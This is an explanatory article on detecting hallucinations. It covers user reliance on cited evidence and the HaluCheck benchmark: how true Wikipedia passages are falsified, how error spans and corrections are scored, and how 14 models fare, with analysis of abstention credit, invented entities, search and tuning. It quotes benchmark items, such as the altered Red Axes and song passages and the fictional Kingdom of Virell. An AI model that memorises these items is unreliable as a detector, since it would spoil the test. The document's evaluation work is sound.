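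*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that listing sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, but participants opened a source only 22% to 28% of the time. In an earlier study of health questions, the figure was about 7%. The sources may therefore have worked mainly by making people more careful, or by looking credible.

How often people check the evidence also depends on how easy it is to check. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) placed two evidence documents on the same page as each verdict, and 64% of their 208 participants opened both documents for every claim. With the evidence this accessible, explanations that justified the verdict did not produce a statistically significant increase in reliance on wrong verdicts. Participants relied on 39.5% of wrong verdicts when they saw such an explanation and 35.5% when they saw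 none.

However, explanations made participants less likely to open all the evidence, from 83% without an explanation to 57% with one that explained the verdict and 55% with one that explained the system's uncertainty. Participants had only two short documents to read and knew their task was to assess the system, so people in ordinary use probably check less.

People may also open a document without assessing it. Warren and colleagues removed the names of the sources, and some participants judged the evidence by its style instead, taking statistics as a sign that it was reliable.

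## Finding, locating and correcting false statements: HaluCheck, November 2026

A correction is easier for a reader to check than an explanation. If a detector marks "1925" in a sentence about Albert Einstein's Nobel Prize and replaces it with "1921", the reader can check the change with a single search. HaluCheck, a benchmark by Qiu and colleagues, tests this kind of output. The detector reads a text without a supporting document and decides whether it contains a hallucination. If it finds one, it copies out the false words and supplies the correct ones.

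HaluCheck has 42,980 entries in English and Chinese, nearly all of them pairs of a true text and a false version of it.

### How real passages become false ones

To decide what to falsify, Qiu and colleagues looked at the errors that models make unprompted. They picked out the names, dates and numbers in model-written descriptions and found that numbers and dates were wrong especially often. They chose three kinds of change. Misattribution gives a person, place or organisation an attribute that belongs to another. Numerical deviation changes a date, a count or a ratio. Detail invention adds a plausible but unfounded event or fact.

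The true texts come from Wikipedia and from question-answering datasets, which supplied 59% of the English pairs. For each Wikipedia passage, a program lists the names, dates and numbers and selects about 10%, 25% or 60% of them. A language model then alters these at one of three degrees of subtlety:

| Degree | Typical change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Obvious | An unrelated substitute or a large shift | The Israeli music duo Red Axes, formed in 2010, becomes a Norwegian duo formed in 1985 |
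| Moderate | A substitute of the same type | The Indian actress Tina Datta, who starred in *Uttaran*, becomes a Bangladeshi actress who starred in *Naagin* |
| Subtle | A close substitute, a small shift or an invented detail | A song's 29-week run becomes 28 weeks, its record number changes from Victor 20-1637 to 20-1638, and the text gains a false reference to *Variety* magazine |

Three models from different developers wrote the alterations, and a passage stayed in the benchmark only if all three rated it highly. Reviewers manually checked 100 English samples and judged every sample valid, along with 98.19% of the individual alterations. But the reviewers knew the labels. Nobody tried to find the errors without them, so there is no human score to compare with the models' scores.

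The false passages also read much like the true ones. Qiu and colleagues measured how predictable the texts were to a small language model, and the average perplexity was 12.14 for false English passages and 11.05 for true ones. The Chinese figures were almost equal. The English gap might still help a detector slightly. Qiu and colleagues do not report results for a classifier that uses only length and wording, the kind of test that exposed the shortcut in HaluEval.

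A separate part of HaluCheck contains records of AI agents at work. Each false version of a record has an unfounded plan, a wrong tool call or a misread result at one step. GPT-5.4 had the highest accuracy on this part in English, at 72.36%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest in Chinese, at 64.55%.

### How the benchmark scores locations and corrections

Span F1 measures whether a detector finds the false words. Another language model matches the detector's spans to the gold spans that refer to the same errors.

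The passage about Red Axes has three false spans: "Norwegian", "1985" and "Reykjavik", the duo's supposed base. Suppose a detector marks "Norwegian", "1985" and "electronic", which correctly describes the duo's music. Two of its three spans are right and it has found two of the three errors, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.67.

The correction rate covers only the errors that the detector located. If the detector correctly changes "Norwegian" to "Israeli" but changes "1985" to "2005" instead of "2010", its correction rate is 50%. Failing to locate the error "Reykjavik" doesn't lower this figure, so readers have to consider it together with span F1.

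A wrong verdict also affects span F1. If a detector flags a true passage, every span it marks there is a false alarm. If it clears a false passage, it misses every error. An "uncertain" verdict comes without spans, so the detector also misses every error if the passage is false.

Using a model to match spans avoids some of the disagreements over where spans start and end that make other benchmarks' span scores hard to compare, but the scores still depend on the matching method. When Qiu and colleagues counted any overlap as a match instead, the average span F1 rose from 36.8 to 44.4. The models' relative scores barely changed, with a correlation of 0.97 between the two methods. For corrections, the correlation was only 0.65, so how a model compares with others is less certain.

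### Results on altered passages

Qiu and colleagues tested 14 models. These are the English results for seven of them, in per cent. The third column, accuracy on committed answers, leaves out the items on which the model answered "uncertain":

| Model | Accuracy | "Uncertain" | Accuracy on committed answers | Span F1 | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.87 | 16.63 | 92 | 72.95 | 86.00 |
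| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.53 | 0.85 | 82 | 60.12 | 72.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 72.10 | 8.50 | 74 | 46.99 | 64.57 |
| GPT-5.4 | 71.33 | 15.75 | 75 | 42.88 | 63.83 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 65.28 | 55.55 | 84 | 42.61 | 57.16 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 54.80 | 1.60 | 55 | 23.65 | 21.12 |
| Qwen3-8B | 53.75 | 0.30 | 54 | 25.38 | 14.99 |

Half of the test passages are false, so guessing would be right about half the time. The two lowest-scoring models, both small, did little better than that. Gemini 3.1 Pro was well ahead of GPT-5.4, especially at locating errors.

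Few models could reliably correct the false spans they found. Gemini located and correctly replaced about 63% of all false spans (0.73 × 0.86), assuming its span recall was close to its span F1. The same estimate gives 27% for GPT-5.4 and 5% for the Llama model. Correcting an error takes more knowledge than flagging one. For example, a detector may flag Victor 20-1638 as the wrong record number for a song without being able to supply the right one, 20-1637.

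Detecting that a passage is false is also easier when it contains several errors, because noticing one is enough. A detector that notices each error with a probability of 25% would flag a passage with six independent errors

1 − 0.75⁶ = 82%

of the time, although it misses three-quarters of the false spans. This may explain an odd result. Averaged over the models, recall for false passages was 87.5% at the obvious degree, 76.7% at the moderate degree and 81.6% at the subtle degree, so the subtle passages were not the hardest. Some of them contain an invented detail on top of the altered names and numbers, which gives the detector one more chance.

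High recall also came with many false alarms. The 14 models averaged about 82% recall but only about 65% accuracy. On a balanced test, this implies they earned only about half of the available points on true passages.

A detector with a good verdict score may still fail to locate the error. *MedHal-Loc* (2026) tested several types of detector on 295 medical statements with known false words. One detector, AdaTriple, located the errors no better than chance, although its F1 for detecting them was competitive. In HaluCheck, the stronger language models were usually better at both tasks, but readers who need to know which words are wrong still need a separate score for locating errors.

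### Why half a point does not reward abstaining

Qiu and colleagues allow "uncertain" verdicts, an idea they took from Kalai and colleagues, and give half a point for each. A detector that always abstains therefore scores 50%, the same as one that guesses at random.

Accuracy on committed answers follows from the published figures. If A is the reported accuracy and U is the share of "uncertain" verdicts, then

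accuracy on committed answers = (A − 0.5U) / (1 − U)

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, this is (0.849 − 0.083) / (1 − 0.166), or about 92%. GPT-5 Mini gave a definite verdict on only 44% of the passages, but its definite verdicts were more accurate than GPT-5.4's, at 84% compared with 75%. GPT-5 Mini may have answered only the easier passages, so the difference doesn't prove that it is the better detector.

The half point for answering "uncertain" is also too little to make abstaining worthwhile. A verdict that is correct with probability p earns p points on average, and with only two labels, the likelier one always has a probability of at least 0.5. A detector with accurate confidence estimates therefore never raises its expected score by abstaining. GPT-5 Mini would have matched GPT-5.4's score by guessing correctly on 61% of the passages it abstained on.

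A penalty for wrong verdicts would change this. If a correct verdict earned 1 point, "uncertain" earned 0 and a wrong verdict cost 3 points, answering would pay only when

p − 3(1 − p) > 0

that is, when p is above 0.75. The right penalty depends on the use. An editor who reviews every uncertain passage can tolerate many abstentions, while an automatic filter needs a verdict on nearly everything. For either purpose, the share of passages judged and the accuracy on those passages are more informative together than the combined score.

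### Invented people, places and institutions

HaluCheck also includes 500 texts in each language about things that don't exist. One describes lunar ceremonies in the "Kingdom of Virell", led by the "Order of Selvath". These texts test something different from the altered passages, because there are no facts about an invented subject to contradict. A detector can flag the kingdom as possibly invented, but without a search it can't easily rule out an obscure real place.

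The reported score for these texts is recall, which seems to show the strongest models doing worst. Gemini 3.1 Pro had a recall of 53.4% in English, compared with 95.9% for Qwen3-8B. However, the definition in the appendix gives half credit for "uncertain" here too:

recall = (flagged + 0.5 × uncertain) / all invented texts

The published figures therefore reveal how many invented texts each model accepted as real:

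| Model, English texts, per cent | Flagged as false | "Uncertain" | Accepted as real | Reported recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.8 | 93.2 | 0 | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.0 | 92.0 | 0 | 54.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 12.2 | 0 | 93.9 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 93.4 | 6.6 | 0 | 96.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 85.2 | 10.4 | 4.4 | 90.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 94.8 | 2.2 | 3.0 | 95.9 |

The leading models accepted none of the English texts as real, and their recall was low only because they abstained. Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted 2.0% of the Chinese texts and GPT-5.4 accepted 2.2%, while some open models accepted more than a fifth.

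Qiu and colleagues interpret the abstentions as a sign that stronger models are better at knowing what they don't know. The abstentions could also come from the prompt, if stronger models are better at following examples. The prompt's worked example of an "uncertain" verdict is a sentence about a little-known novelist, Marcus Halloway, winning a regional literary prize. A model that follows this example closely would answer "uncertain" for other unfamiliar names, even though the gold label for every invented text is "hallucinated".

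The test also has no real but obscure subjects for comparison. A detector that flagged every text would have a recall of 100%, and Qwen3-8B may have flagged nearly every text, since it was close to chance on altered passages. GPT-5 Mini abstained on over half of the altered and true passages but confidently rejected 93% of the invented ones, so it must have responded to some difference. That difference could be the lack of any memory of the subject, or something in the way models write about imaginary places.

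### Missing knowledge

A detector without search must have learned either the fact or something that rules out the false version. Models that have learned more facts should therefore be better at both writing true statements and finding false ones. Qiu and colleagues tested this by having the 14 models write descriptions of Chinese Wikipedia subjects and scoring the descriptions with FActScore. The scores had a correlation of 0.83 with span F1 on the Chinese passages. General ability could explain part of this correlation, since a stronger model tends to be better at most tasks.

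Step-by-step reasoning helps when a model encodes the relevant facts but doesn't use them in a quick judgement. Five Qwen3 models were better on average at finding and correcting false spans with reasoning switched on. One example text included the claim that Samsung TV Plus works with the webOS operating system. The model's reasoning correctly identified webOS as LG's system and Tizen as the one Samsung's televisions run. In another example, reasoning corrected a model's misjudgement of a true statement about the director of a 2014 crime film.

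On invented subjects, reasoning made the Qwen3 models abstain less and raised their recall. The higher recall is weaker evidence of better judgement, because every text in that part is false and any switch from "uncertain" to "hallucinated" raises the score. Reasoning also can't recover a fact that the model never learned and can't infer from other facts, such as whether a record number ends in 7 or 8, or the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' theory.

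HaluCheck does not include the newest models. Qiu and colleagues tested no Claude model, and the Gemini and GPT models they tested predate Gemini 4 and GPT-6.2 Astra. Claude Fable 5.2 came out only on 9 November 2026, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best detector in HaluCheck, scores 30 on a broad index of general AI capabilities, while Gemini 4 Argon scores 53, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Newer models may detect errors considerably better than those in the study.

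Language models still have gaps in their knowledge. Artificial Analysis' AA-Omniscience benchmark asks factual questions on many subjects, and Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58% of them correctly, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The benchmark also measures how often a model guesses wrongly instead of admitting that it doesn't know, as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. This rate was 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

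These rates describe answers to questions, so they don't measure how well the models would judge an existing text. But they show that even leading models often lack the fact they need, and that some of them usually answer anyway. Argon guessed least but answered only 48% of the questions correctly, 10 percentage points below Carbon, so a low rate doesn't imply greater knowledge. A detector that behaved this way would rarely label a statement false without grounds, but it would leave many statements unchecked.

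### Poor evidence and weak comparison

Search can supply a fact that the model lacks. When Qiu and colleagues added web search results to the prompt, the five Qwen3 models became better at detecting, locating and correcting errors, and abstained less. Search generally helped more than reasoning did. Weaker models gained more than stronger ones, but some still did worse with search than the top models did without it.

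The check can still fail in two ways after a search. The results may be incomplete or be about the wrong subject, or the model may receive the right fact and overlook the conflict. In the song passage, the model has to compare a six-digit record number and a number of weeks with a page that may be long and mostly irrelevant.

The search experiment does not separate these causes, because the quality of the search results varied from item to item. Including the original, unaltered passage in the prompt would separate them, since any remaining error would be a failure to compare two texts. In FactCHD's similar test with gold evidence, a small model from 2023 still struggled to compare quantities, but we can't tell from that how much of the problem remains with Qwen3.

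HaluCheck may also make search look more useful than it would be elsewhere. Many of its passages are altered Wikipedia text, and a search on the subject will often return the original article or a copy of it. The detector then only has to find the differences between two nearly identical texts. The facts needed to check an ordinary chatbot answer may be spread over several pages and worded quite differently.

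### Error patterns that do not transfer

Tuning a model to detect false statements can raise its score without adding the facts a detector needs. Qiu and colleagues used LoRA to tune Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B on three sets of HaluCheck data: Chinese text, English text and English agent records. Each set had 5,000 examples, half true and half false, and the models went through them three times. The training prompts left out the "uncertain" option, so the models learned to return a definite verdict every time.

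The tuned models were better at detecting, locating and correcting errors on HaluCheck's own test set. Since the training and test sets shared no passages or facts, Qiu and colleagues attribute the gains to learned patterns of hallucination. The tuned models may have learned something general, such as checking dates more carefully, or something specific to the three models that wrote the false passages for both training and testing. FactCHD's large gains from tuning were ambiguous in the same way.

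To find out, they tested the tuned models on data from elsewhere:

| External test | Items without errors | Items with errors | Effect of tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese answers from C-Faith | 1,000 | 1,000 | Substantial improvement |
| English answers based on HaluEval | 1,000 | 1,000 | Worse |
| English agent records from AgentHallu | 250 | 443 | Worse |

Tuning therefore made the models worse on two of the three tests. Qiu and colleagues suspect that the external tests contain different types of error and more complex contexts.

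For the English text test, the researchers had a language model write new false answers to HaluEval's questions, so the errors were again artificial. The tuned models failed to apply what they had learned from one set of requested errors to another, so a switch to ordinary chatbot mistakes can't explain the result. Unfamiliarity with short answers probably isn't the whole reason either, because most of HaluCheck's English pairs came from question-answering data. The Chinese improvement shows that transfer is possible, but one dataset isn't enough to establish what made it work.

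For untuned models, HaluCheck predicts performance on natural errors fairly well. Qiu and colleagues ran all 14 models on 400 texts from three collections of errors and compared the results with those on HaluCheck. The correlation for accuracy was 0.95 in English and 0.87 in Chinese, and the correlation for recall in English was 0.70. On agent records, the correlation was 0.69 for F1 but only 0.17 for accuracy, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with 14 models.

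A correlation of 0.95 means that models that score higher on HaluCheck also tend to score higher on natural errors. The scores themselves can still differ, since the correlation would be the same if every model were 20 points less accurate on natural errors. The models in the study range from near chance to 85%, which also makes a high correlation easier to reach than it would be among several leading models.

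The correlation is even less informative about a detector tuned on HaluCheck. The 14 models were not trained on the benchmark's false passages, so their scores mostly reflected abilities they would also use elsewhere. Tuning can raise the HaluCheck score without improving detection elsewhere, as the drop on the English answers shows. To choose between a tuned detector and an untuned one, a developer would need to test both on errors from the models and subjects the detector is meant to check.
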